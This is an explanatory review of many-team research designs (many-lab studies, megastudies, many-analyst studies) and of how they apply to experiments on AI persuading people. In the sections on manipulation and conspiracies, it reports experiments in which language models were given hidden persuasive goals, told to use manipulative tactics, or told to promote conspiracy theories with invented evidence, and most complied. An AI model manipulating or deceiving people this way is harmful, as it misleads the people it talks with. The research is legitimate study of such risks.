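# Megastudies and many-team research designs for studying how AI influences people

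## Four research designs and the problems they address

Research on how artificial intelligence (AI) influences people addresses three main questions: how far AI can persuade people to change what they believe or do, when people trust AI that is wrong, and how well people oversee AI by checking its work and correcting or stopping it when it errs. Psychologists and economists developed megastudies and many-team studies, mostly since 2011, for questions of this kind in their own fields. These designs use many laboratories, treatments, analysts or versions of an experiment to study one question, so that the answer depends less on the choices of a single research team.

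People who work on AI safety need experiments on human beings because testing an AI system alone doesn't show how people respond to it. A developer can count how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, but the harm depends on how many patients follow it. Many plans for controlling AI rely on a person who reviews the system's output, and their effectiveness depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Overestimating AI's persuasive power can lead a government to restrict something harmless, and overestimating reviewers' skill can lead a company to release a system that nobody effectively checks. The findings also have to apply to newer models, since developers replace theirs often, and to the voters or patients a regulator wants to know about, although the participants are often paid volunteers on a website.

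### What one experiment can establish

Suppose researchers want to know whether a conversation with a chatbot changes people's support for a new tax. They use random assignment, in which a computer decides by chance whether each participant talks with the chatbot about the tax or about something unrelated. Each of the two conditions is a treatment arm, and the unrelated conversation, which serves as the comparison, is the control condition. Because chance alone sorts the participants, the two groups will on average be alike in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If support for the tax then differs by more than chance would explain, the conversation about the tax is the cause.

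Suppose support, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 5 points higher in the arm that discussed the tax. With other participants, the difference would have been somewhat larger or smaller. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. If it is 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or about 2.1 to 7.9. Over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so researchers would call the effect statistically significant at the 5% level. To compare the effect with the result of a study that used a different scale, such as a seven-point one, they divide it by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how widely answers spread. If the SD is 25 points, the effect is 0.2 SD.

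The confidence interval accounts only for chance in who took part. It is valid only if the researchers would have analysed the data the same way whatever the data looked like. It applies only to this kind of participant, this chatbot, this topic and this way of measuring support.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

When a treatment has an effect of exactly zero, called a null effect, a single analysis at the 5% significance level still has a one-in-twenty chance of giving a significant result, which is a false positive. If a researcher runs five independent analyses of a null effect, the probability that none gives a false positive is 0.95⁵ = 0.774, which leaves a 22.6% chance of at least one. If the researcher reports only a significant analysis, readers cannot distinguish this from a study that ran a single test.

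Different analyses of the same dataset overlap, and correlated analyses are less likely than independent ones to produce at least one false positive. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments with no true effect. A researcher who could test either of two moderately correlated outcomes, or their average, found a significant result in 9.5% of them, compared with the 14.3% expected from three independent tests. But the rate rose to 60.7% when the researcher could also add ten participants per condition after a first look at the results, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions.

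Simmons and his co-authors named such choices "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning defensible decisions in running and analysing a study that can change its result. In about 30 articles that used reaction times, they found that researchers had used different rules for discarding responses as "too fast". Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped responses quicker than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them afterwards. To show that such choices can produce a false finding, the three ran a real experiment with 20 students, reported its data truthfully and used ordinary statistics. Their analysis found that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who had listened to a different song.

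This can happen even when a researcher is honest and runs only one test. The researcher may look at the data and choose a sensible analysis, but might well have chosen a different sensible one if the data had looked different. The reported p-value, which is the probability of data at least this extreme if the true effect were zero, then has no clear meaning, because nobody can count the tests the researcher might have run.

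This flexibility explains why nearly all published results in psychology were significant, even though most samples were too small to detect the effects researchers were looking for. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, argue that researchers reanalysed most failed studies until they produced significant results, rather than leaving them unpublished. Psychologists came to recognise the problem between 2010 and 2012, when a leading journal published nine experiments in support of precognition, a prominent social psychologist confessed to decades of fabricated data, and a team failed to reproduce a famous finding that thoughts of old age make people walk more slowly. The period became known as the replication crisis. In 2011 the psychologist Brian Nosek began to organise projects in which independent laboratories repeated published studies. In large replication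 projects in psychology and economics, effects have averaged only about half their published size, according to Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*.

Many-lab studies grew directly out of those projects. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, treats many-analyst studies as part of the same body of evidence because they measure uncertainty that a single analysis cannot reveal. Megastudies grew at least as much out of a practical complaint in public policy, that hundreds of separate experiments had not shown officials which treatment worked best.

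### What preregistration fixes and what it leaves open

Preregistration is the most widespread remedy and takes fewer resources than any of the four designs. It is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses and planned analyses, made before the researchers see the data. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) describe its purpose as keeping predictions separate from explanations that researchers thought of afterwards. Both are useful in science, but only a prediction can be proved wrong by the study's data. Once the plan is public, researchers can no longer choose their tests based on the results, and readers can count the tests, correct for their number, and see what the paper left out. Nosek and colleagues cite a comparison of registered studies with the resulting papers, in which 40% of the papers omitted at least one experimental condition and 70%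 at least one outcome.

How well preregistration works depends on how much the plan specifies. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 106 preregistrations against a list of 29 "degrees of freedom", which are choices a plan can leave open, such as the exact hypothesis or the rule for outliers. Half of the preregistrations used a form with 26 detailed questions, and half used a form with almost no guidance. The detailed form left fewer choices open, but neither form settled all of them. Two trained readers agreed on the number of hypotheses in a preregistration only 14% of the time.

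Evidence from economics is similar. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals for signs of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Preregistration alone made no detectable difference, but the signs were weaker where researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, and careful researchers may write more of them, so the comparison doesn't prove that the plans reduced p-hacking.

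Researchers also depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality*, an assessment of 27 early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, found departures in 25 of them, and only one research team disclosed all of its departures. A departure can be sensible. For example, a team that studies infants may not have foreseen that some would fall asleep. But readers who aren't told about a change will assume that the reported analysis was the planned one.

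Preregistration leaves two problems unsolved, even when the plan is detailed and the researchers follow it. First, they may have piloted several versions of the experiment and registered the one that gave the biggest effect, which Holzmeister and colleagues call design hacking. Second, the plan commits them to one population, one design and one analysis, so the study doesn't show what other equally reasonable choices would have produced.

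### Heterogeneity

Statisticians use the word heterogeneity for variation in the true effect from one setting to another, beyond what chance would produce. Holzmeister and colleagues divide it by its source:

- Population heterogeneity is variation across groups of people. The chatbot might move students more than pensioners, or Danes more than Brazilians.
- Design heterogeneity is variation across ways of testing the same hypothesis. One team might let people chat for two minutes about a tax, another for twenty minutes about immigration.
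- Analytical heterogeneity is variation across defensible analyses of the data, such as different rules for excluding inattentive participants.

The standard model for all of this, the random-effects model, adds one term to the usual picture of an experiment:

observed effect = average effect + setting-specific deviation + sampling error

The setting-specific deviation is the difference between the true effect in one setting and the average true effect over all settings. Its standard deviation is τ (tau). Sampling error is the chance variation described earlier. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't change τ.

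Return to the 5-point persuasion effect, and let it now be an average over many settings, again with a standard error of 1.5. The confidence interval for that average is still 2.1 to 7.9. Someone who plans to use the result in a new country or with a new kind of conversation needs something else, the prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall. It combines both kinds of uncertainty:

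average effect ± 1.96 × √(τ² + standard error²)

With τ = 3, the square root is √(9 + 2.25) = 3.35, and the interval runs from about −1.6 to 11.6. The chatbot clearly persuades people on average, but in a new setting it might do nothing, backfire slightly or work twice as well as expected. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the effect would be negative in about 7% of new settings. Millions of participants would not narrow the interval much, because even with a standard error of zero it would run from −0.9 to 10.9.

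Readers of a single experiment face more uncertainty than this. The experiment's own setting also has an unknown deviation, so τ² counts twice in the variance, and the same 5 points with the same standard error would give an interval from −3.8 to 13.8. One setting also isn't enough to estimate τ, so its value has to come from elsewhere or be guessed.

Medicine has real cases of the same pattern. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 22 trials of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. The programmes improved quality of life by an average of 7.4 points on a 105-point questionnaire (confidence interval 4.5 to 10.3). The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 20 points to a worsening of 5.

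Siemens and colleagues replace the multiplier 1.96 in the prediction interval with a larger one that depends on the number of studies. For ten settings it is 2.26, which would widen the chatbot interval to about −2.6 to 12.6. Even then, 95% is the average coverage over many such intervals, so a reader cannot tell what share of true effects a single published interval covers. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) shows by simulation that with few studies, most intervals cover nearly all true effects, but some cover far fewer than 95%.

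If the three kinds of heterogeneity are independent of one another, their squares add up:

τ² = τ²(population) + τ²(design) + τ²(analysis)

Suppose that in the chatbot example τ is 1 point across populations, 2 across designs and 2 across analyses. The squares add up to 9 (1 + 4 + 4), so the total τ is 3, as before. A project that repeated one fixed experiment in many countries would capture only the variation across populations. Its prediction interval would run from 1.5 to 8.5, well above zero. That interval would be right for predicting the result of the same experiment in one more country, but much too narrow for the general claim that chatbots persuade people. This matters because, in the studies that Holzmeister and colleagues collected, results varied less across populations than across designs and analyses.

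Which components of heterogeneity a reader should count depends on the claim. A ministry that cares only about its own citizens, and has a random sample of them, can ignore variation across countries. Holzmeister and colleagues argue that variation across designs and analyses can't be ignored in the same way, because hardly anyone wants to know whether a hypothesis is true under one particular questionnaire and regression. They also calculate how heterogeneity affects the credibility of a single significant result. In a hypothetical field where 30% of hypotheses are true and every experiment has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, 88.5% of significant results are correct if there is no heterogeneity. If heterogeneity doubles the real uncertainty of each estimate, only 49.2% are correct as statements about the average population, design and analysis.

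### The four designs

Each of the four designs lets one ingredient of a study vary and holds the others as still as possible.

In a many-lab study, many laboratories separately run the same experimental protocol, or one team runs it in many populations. Because the procedure and analysis are the same everywhere, differences in results beyond chance point to differences between the populations. However, laboratories also differ in their staff, their rooms and how anonymous participants feel, which Holzmeister and colleagues count as part of the design, so these studies don't perfectly separate the effects of population and design.

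A megastudy is one experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same kind of people with the same outcome measure. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, reserve the word for very large field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary lives and have an objectively recorded outcome such as a vaccination. Others use it more broadly. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* requires only common outcomes, common control conditions and a common population. The broader definition suits research on AI, where many experiments take place online and the outcome is often an opinion. Independent teams usually submit the treatments. One team can write them all, but then the range of treatments is limited to that team's ideas.

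In a many-design study, independent teams each design their own experiment to test the same hypothesis. The organisers then randomly assign participants from one pool to the experiments. *Competition and moral behavior*, a project with 45 such experiments, explains that random allocation removes differences between populations and a standard analysis removes differences between analysts, so any remaining variation beyond chance comes from the designs.

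In a many-analyst study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same dataset, each in the way it thinks best. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) recommends that the teams not discuss their analyses until all have reported, and that the organisers keep their own expectations to themselves. Even two analysts can be enough to expose a fragile conclusion. The guidance cites two papers in *Surgery* that used the same data on appendix operations and reached opposite conclusions about whether a retrieval bag prevents infections.

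| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | Heterogeneity it measures | Degrees of freedom it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-lab study | Laboratory and population | Protocol, outcome measure, analysis | Population | When to stop collecting data, whom to exclude, which sites to report |
| Megastudy | Treatment | Population, outcome measure, control condition, time period | None of the three directly; it measures differences between treatments | Which outcome and control group to use, whether to report treatments that failed |
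| Many-design study | Experimental design | Hypothesis, pool of participants, analysis | Design | Which design to run and report |
| Many-analyst study | Analysis | Hypothesis, dataset | Analytical | Which analysis to report |

Unlike the other designs in the table, a megastudy compares the effects of different causes, such as twenty persuasive messages, whereas heterogeneity is variation in one cause's effect across settings. The distinction is less clear when several treatments are versions of one idea, because the spread of their effects then gives a rough picture of design heterogeneity. Megastudies also introduce a selection problem called the winner's curse. The treatment that looks best among many has usually benefited from chance, so its measured effect tends to overstate the true one.

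The standard random-effects model for combining results treats them as coming from separate samples, but in a many-analyst study every team analyses the same data. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) criticises earlier projects for using the model anyway. A cleaner method would give each analyst a different random slice of a large dataset, but as of 2024 Holzmeister and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

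All four designs can be preregistered and combined with one another. Holzmeister and colleagues would like independent teams to each propose a design and an analysis. Organisers would register everything in advance and run each proposal on its own random group of participants, if possible in several populations. Such a project could measure all three kinds of heterogeneity together, but it would use money and participants that could have gone to many ordinary experiments. Holzmeister and colleagues also accept that funders and hiring committees would have to change what they reward before such projects became common.

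## The same experiment repeated in many places

In a many-lab study, researchers run the same experiment in different places, which is the most direct way to learn how much a result depends on location.

### How a many-lab study works

The organisers first choose an effect, usually a published one that other research builds on and that can be tested in a short session. They write a protocol that fixes the materials, the outcome measure, the rules for excluding participants and the main analysis, often with comments from the researchers who first reported the effect. In many projects, a journal reviews this plan before data collection and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Laboratories then volunteer, translate the materials where necessary and recruit people locally, typically students. Each laboratory randomly assigns its own participants to treatment or control, so every site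 produces a complete small experiment. Finally, the organisers combine every site's estimate, whatever the result, in a random-effects model, which gives an average effect and an estimate of τ.

The result from a single site provides little information. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 SD everywhere, and 20 laboratories each test 50 people per condition. The standard error at each site is then about 0.2 SD, and one or two of the laboratories will probably find an effect in the wrong direction. Someone who saw only those results might look for a cultural explanation. The pooled analysis tests whether the estimates vary more across sites than they would by chance.

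Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) ran the first large project of this kind, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, usually called Many Labs 1. They combined 13 published effects into one short session and gave it to 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated, one replicated weakly and two did not replicate. Both failures concerned priming, the idea that a brief cue changes later behaviour. For example, seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative. Results varied far more between effects than between samples.

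Most of those samples were American, so they were a weak test of whether the effects vary by culture. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 effects in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, with 15,305 participants. Fifteen effects were significant in the original direction. The median effect was 0.15 SD, compared with 0.60 SD in the original studies. Eleven of the 28 effects varied detectably across samples, and these were mostly the larger ones. Effects that failed to replicate tended to fail everywhere, not just in some countries.

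The best-known failure to replicate is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. An earlier meta-analysis of nearly 200 experiments estimated the effect at about 0.6 SD. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. Participants did an easy or a demanding version of a task that involved spotting the letter "e", then a second task that required concentration. The average effect was 0.04 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

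### Hidden differences and shared flaws

When a finding fails to replicate, the original researchers often reply that it depends on circumstances the new laboratories did not reproduce. If so, results should differ between laboratories whose circumstances differ. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, looked for such differences in 68 meta-analyses from 13 many-lab projects and found no statistically significant heterogeneity in 48 of them.

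That does not rule out small differences. The three psychologists measured heterogeneity with I², the share of the variation in observed results that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. On average, the projects had only a 43% chance of detecting an I² of 25%, which researchers conventionally call small, but a good chance of detecting medium or large values. I² also depends on sample size. If every laboratory tripled its sample, an I² of 25% would rise to 50% even if τ stayed the same.

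Olsson-Collentine and colleagues also found that larger average effects varied more across labs. When an effect is zero, there is usually nothing for circumstances to strengthen or weaken. Heterogeneity in many-lab studies is therefore low partly because many of the effects they tested turned out to be tiny. That low heterogeneity is a poor guide to AI persuasion, where several of the measured effects are large.

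Laboratories can agree with one another and still all have run the same faulty experiment. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) made this criticism of the ego depletion replication in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*. In the traditional task, participants first spent several minutes crossing out every "e", and then had to break the habit under a new rule. The computerised version left out the first stage, so participants had no habit to resist. If this omission spoiled the experiment, it did so in all 23 laboratories, and adding more would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong effect.

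In reply, Vohs herself led a second project, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), using procedures that experts on the theory had helped to choose. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, the effect was 0.06 SD and not significant. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested the complaint more generally. It took ten replications whose protocols the original researchers had criticised beforehand and compared each protocol with a version revised after expert review. On average, the revised versions gave effects about as small as the criticised ones, so flawed protocols explain few of the failures that researchers have checked in this way. The complaint is still right in principle, because repeating one protocol leaves design heterogeneity unmeasured.

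### Chatbots in three elections

The closest equivalents in AI research are similar experiments that a single team ran in several countries. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, ran such experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the election with a chatbot that argued for one of them, and rated their preference again. The researchers then compared people whose chatbot had argued for one candidate with people whose chatbot had argued for the other.

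This gap was 2.9 points in the United States (confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7, 2,306 participants), 10.0 points in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 points in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot. Including the other versions, the Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and the Polish one had 2,118. The gap adds together movement in opposite directions, so if the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half as much.

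Canadians and Poles seem to have been more than three times as persuadable as Americans, but the experiments differed in more than their participants. Some of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, and these were less persuasive than conversations about policy. The regression results imply a gap of about 3.8 points for the American policy conversations, so the personality conversations explain only a little of the difference. The candidates matter too, since few people had as settled an opinion of Mark Carney or Karol Nawrocki as Americans had of Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without an extreme opinion, the gap between those the chatbot urged to vote yes and those it urged to vote no was 22.7 points. The smallest and largest effects both came from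 the United States, which suggests that the topic matters at least as much as the population.

Three countries are also too few to predict the effect in a fourth. In the random-effects model, the three election results give a τ of about 4.8 points. With three settings, the multiplier for the prediction interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30, and the interval runs from about −17 to 32 points. It includes implausible effects, such as a chatbot driving voters away by 17 points, because three results hardly constrain τ.

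One part of the project comes closer to a many-lab study because it made the same comparison in separate experiments in Canada and Poland. In both, some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to avoid facts and evidence. With this chatbot, the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

The project grew during peer review. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), a referee reviews a version that covered only the United States. The referee objected to this focus, asked for tests with other AI models, and called the prompts "somewhat contrived" because the researchers had written them all. Adding countries addressed the first objection but could not address the one about the prompts, which is another instance of the shared-flaw complaint.

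*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) is a commentary by two political communication researchers who took no part in the experiments. They note that even the American effect is larger than that of the average political advertisement, and that about a third of it remained a month later. They also point out that voters outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore a chatbot. Adding countries to an online study does not remove these limits, because every site shares them.

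### Manipulation in three countries and three domains

In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a more varied set of nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three countries and three domains. The participants were 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Depending on the domain, they considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements.

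A third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments and did not use AI. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option but was instructed not to deceive them. The rest talked with a model that had the same hidden goal and was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards participants could give up bonus money for a related cause, investment or supplement trial. The causes and products were fictitious, as participants learned at the end. The table combines results from the three countries. "Changed sides" counts only people who began on the side opposite the one the cards or the model favoured.

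| Domain and outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had a large advantage over the cards in finance and a smaller one in public policy. In health it had an advantage only when it was instructed to manipulate. Part of this pattern comes from differences between the cards. The health cards, which showed supposed reviews from focus groups, changed more minds than the finance cards, which showed analysts' opinions, or the policy cards, which showed search results. If the health cards had worked only as well as the policy cards, the AI with a hidden goal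 would have seemed 9 points more persuasive than the cards instead of 6 points less. A strict many-lab study prevents this problem by using the same control condition everywhere.

The comparison of countries is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues found that the countries differed on every outcome in every domain, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries were significant. They conclude that results from one region may not hold in another. But they combined the conditions before making these comparisons, so the tests show that people in different countries changed their minds or committed money at different rates, not that the AI increased those rates more in one country than in another. If Indian participants are more willing to sign a petition whatever they have just read, that alone would produce a difference between countries. The results fit this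 explanation, since in health and public policy Indians were more willing to act even though their existing beliefs had strengthened less. The materials also differed between countries. For instance, Indian participants judged a reform of farm subsidies, while British participants judged police use of facial recognition.

A many-lab analysis would first subtract the control result from the AI result within each country, then compare these differences across countries. The experiments collected the data for this, because each country had its own control group.

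### Repeating the conspiracy dialogue

Researchers have repeated one experiment on AI influence several times with much the same procedure. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated their confidence again. Among 2,190 American believers, confidence fell by about 20% on average. The effects in the study's two experiments were 1.15 and 0.79 SD, several times the median effect in *Many Labs 2*, and were still present two months later.

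The same three researchers have since tested variations of the procedure in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Their first experiment used GPT-4 and included 1,290 people. In the version closest to the original, confidence fell by 10.9 points. It fell by similar amounts when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when the AI's answers were half as long. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, confidence fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked with the AI about something unrelated.

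To study the role of trust in AI, the researchers pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about 2 extra points for each step on a seven-point trust scale, and this pattern did not differ detectably between the three experiments. Repeating the experiment also cast doubt on a result that a single study might have reported as a discovery. With GPT-5.2, the dialogue worked better on women than on men by 8.3 points (p = .003), but the other three experiments showed no such difference.

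The procedure has worked less consistently on events in the news. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The dialogue increased trust in the official explanation of the Kirk killing but had no detectable effect on trust in the official explanation of the attack on Trump, perhaps because no clear explanation existed when the experiment took place.

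Repetition by the original group guards against chance results, and preregistration, which the group used for both experiments in *Just the Facts*, limits selective reporting. But the group reused its recruitment methods, its way of deciding who counts as a believer and much of its wording, and these choices can affect the results. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* excluded 1,828 people from the analysis because their answers did not describe a conspiracy belief. An independent team might define a conspiracy belief differently, notice an error in the code or have less reason to hope for a large effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also co-authored the election experiments, so the two most prominent lines of evidence on persuasive dialogue are not independent of each other.

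Independence also matters here because Google DeepMind was evaluating its own product. Its researchers found and corrected a data-filtering error that had affected the reported links between manipulative tactics and changes in belief. Outside laboratories running the same protocol would have provided a check that did not depend on the company.

### When the treatment is a model that changes

A laboratory that repeats a chatbot experiment may find that the developer has updated or withdrawn the model, whereas one that repeats the ego-depletion experiment in ten years can use the same list of words. Two sites that use the same prompt six months apart may therefore be testing different treatments, and researchers could mistake a difference caused by the model for a difference between populations.

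How much the choice of model matters depends on what the AI has to do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. Their final experiment randomly assigned each of 1,272 participants to one of four models, with a prompt that allowed the models to invent evidence. When the models were told to promote the theory, belief rose by 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 with Grok 4 and 16 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, because that model mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, compared with 88% to 97% for the other three.

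If an organiser had switched from one of the other models to GPT-5.2 halfway through a many-lab study, the effect would have reversed at the later sites. The same switch might have gone unnoticed in a debunking experiment, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 both reduced conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts*. Stable results across a model and its successor on one task are no evidence that the two are interchangeable on another.

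The simplest precaution is to fix the treatment. The protocol would name the exact version of the model, the full prompt and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the wording varies from one answer to the next. All sites would collect their data within a few weeks and keep every conversation, so that the organisers could check whether the AI had followed the prompt. A model with openly published weights is safer, because laboratories can store a copy that no company can alter. The drawback is that the results describe only one model, which its developer may have replaced by the time the study is published.

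The alternative is to vary the model, which requires randomly assigning participants to models within every site. If Danish participants all used one model and Brazilians another, nobody could separate the effect of the country from that of the model. In the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues compared a GPT model with DeepSeek and Llama and found no significant difference in persuasion. With 766 participants across the three, however, the estimated difference between GPT and DeepSeek was compatible with anything from 7 points in GPT's favour to 6 in DeepSeek's. Estimating both country and model differences precisely requires a large sample. Ten sites, each with four models and a control group, would need 10,000 participants to have 200 people in every group.

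## Megastudies: many treatments measured on one outcome

A many-lab study shows how much the effect of one treatment varies from place to place. But a health ministry that wants more people vaccinated usually has to choose one message from a dozen plausible ones. A megastudy compares them in a single experiment.

### How a megastudy works

The organisers begin with a partner that can deliver the treatments and record the outcome, such as a pharmacy chain, or with a company that recruits people for online surveys. They fix the population, the outcome measure, the length of the experiment and the limits on treatments, such as a maximum number of text messages. Then they ask for ideas from invited teams or through an open call. They merge similar proposals, drop any that the partner can't deliver, and choose among the rest by expert judgement or lottery. Duckworth and Milkman recommend an outcome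 that the partner can record for every participant, including people who lose interest. A gym's entry records are therefore more suitable than step counters, which unmotivated people stop syncing.

A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of the treatments or to the control group. Since all the treatments share one control group, the study needs far fewer people than a series of separate experiments. Organisers often make this group larger than the others because every treatment is compared with it. If the control group happens to score unusually low, every treatment's estimated effect will be too high by the same amount, but the order of the treatments won't change.

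Many organisers also collect forecasts of the effects before anyone sees the results, so that they can check any later claim that the outcome was obvious. They then analyse all the treatments together under one preregistered plan.

Duckworth and Milkman describe a megastudy of flu vaccination at Walmart pharmacies in 2020. The organisers wrote to about 100 behavioural scientists, received more than 30 designs and kept nine, which contained 22 text-message treatments. Nearly 700,000 patients took part. All 22 treatments raised the vaccination rate compared with sending no message, and the most successful told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you". A competition to improve social media feeds later used a similar open call to find ranking algorithms.

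### Why separate studies make poor rankings

Suppose one team reports that its chatbot script moved opinions by 5 points, and another team reports 3 points for a different script. The first script may be better, but the gap could have many other explanations. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) lists differences in samples, recruitment, tasks, outcome measures, statistical analysis, location and time of year.

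In the random-effects model, if τ is 3 points, as in the earlier chatbot example, the difference between two settings has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. A 2-point gap between two studies is then weak evidence that one script works better than the other, however many people took part. A megastudy tests both scripts in the same setting, so any effect of the setting that is the same for both cancels out in the comparison.

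Comparing scripts within one megastudy cancels out only the factors that affect all the scripts equally. The script that works best among American students might not work best among Polish pensioners. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, a critical essay on the method, calls this a Catch-22: the more results depend on context, the more a fair comparison requires a megastudy, but the less we can learn from its ranking about any other context.

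### Gym visits

Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues made the design well known in 2021 with an experiment on 61,293 members of an American gym chain who had signed up for a programme to build exercise habits. Thirty scientists from 15 universities, working in small teams, designed 53 four-week versions of the programme, which combined reminders, messages and small payments. Members of the control group were not contacted again after signing up.

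The control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. Twenty-four of the 53 programmes produced a statistically significant increase, ranging from 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week (9% to 27%). The best one paid people a small bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, according to a press release from Nature Asia.

The study was large, but most of its arms had fewer than 1,000 people. Collins points out that with groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 visits or more, while nearly all the estimated effects lay between zero and 0.40. The programme with the largest estimated effect was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. The experiment therefore gave good evidence that such programmes work, but much weaker evidence about which one a gym should choose.

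### Partisan hostility and support for democracy

The Strengthening Democracy Challenge tested ways to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans and to strengthen their commitment to democratic rules (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*). An open call brought in 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries. With the help of 29 experts, the organisers chose 25, of which 18 had never appeared in earlier research. They tested these online on 32,059 Americans, with about 5,600 in the main control group and about 1,000 in each treatment group. The table gives results for the three main outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

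| Outcome | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction | Treatments that increased it | Share of effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility towards the other party | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points | 0 | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points | 4 | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points | 1 | 53% |

The figures for two weeks later come from a follow-up of ten of the more successful treatments. Six still reduced hostility significantly. For the other two outcomes, only one of the ten effects that Voelkel and colleagues retested was still significant, so the 53% in the last row is a very rough estimate.

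Measuring several outcomes exposed side effects. One video showed unrest and repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, followed by scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The video reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

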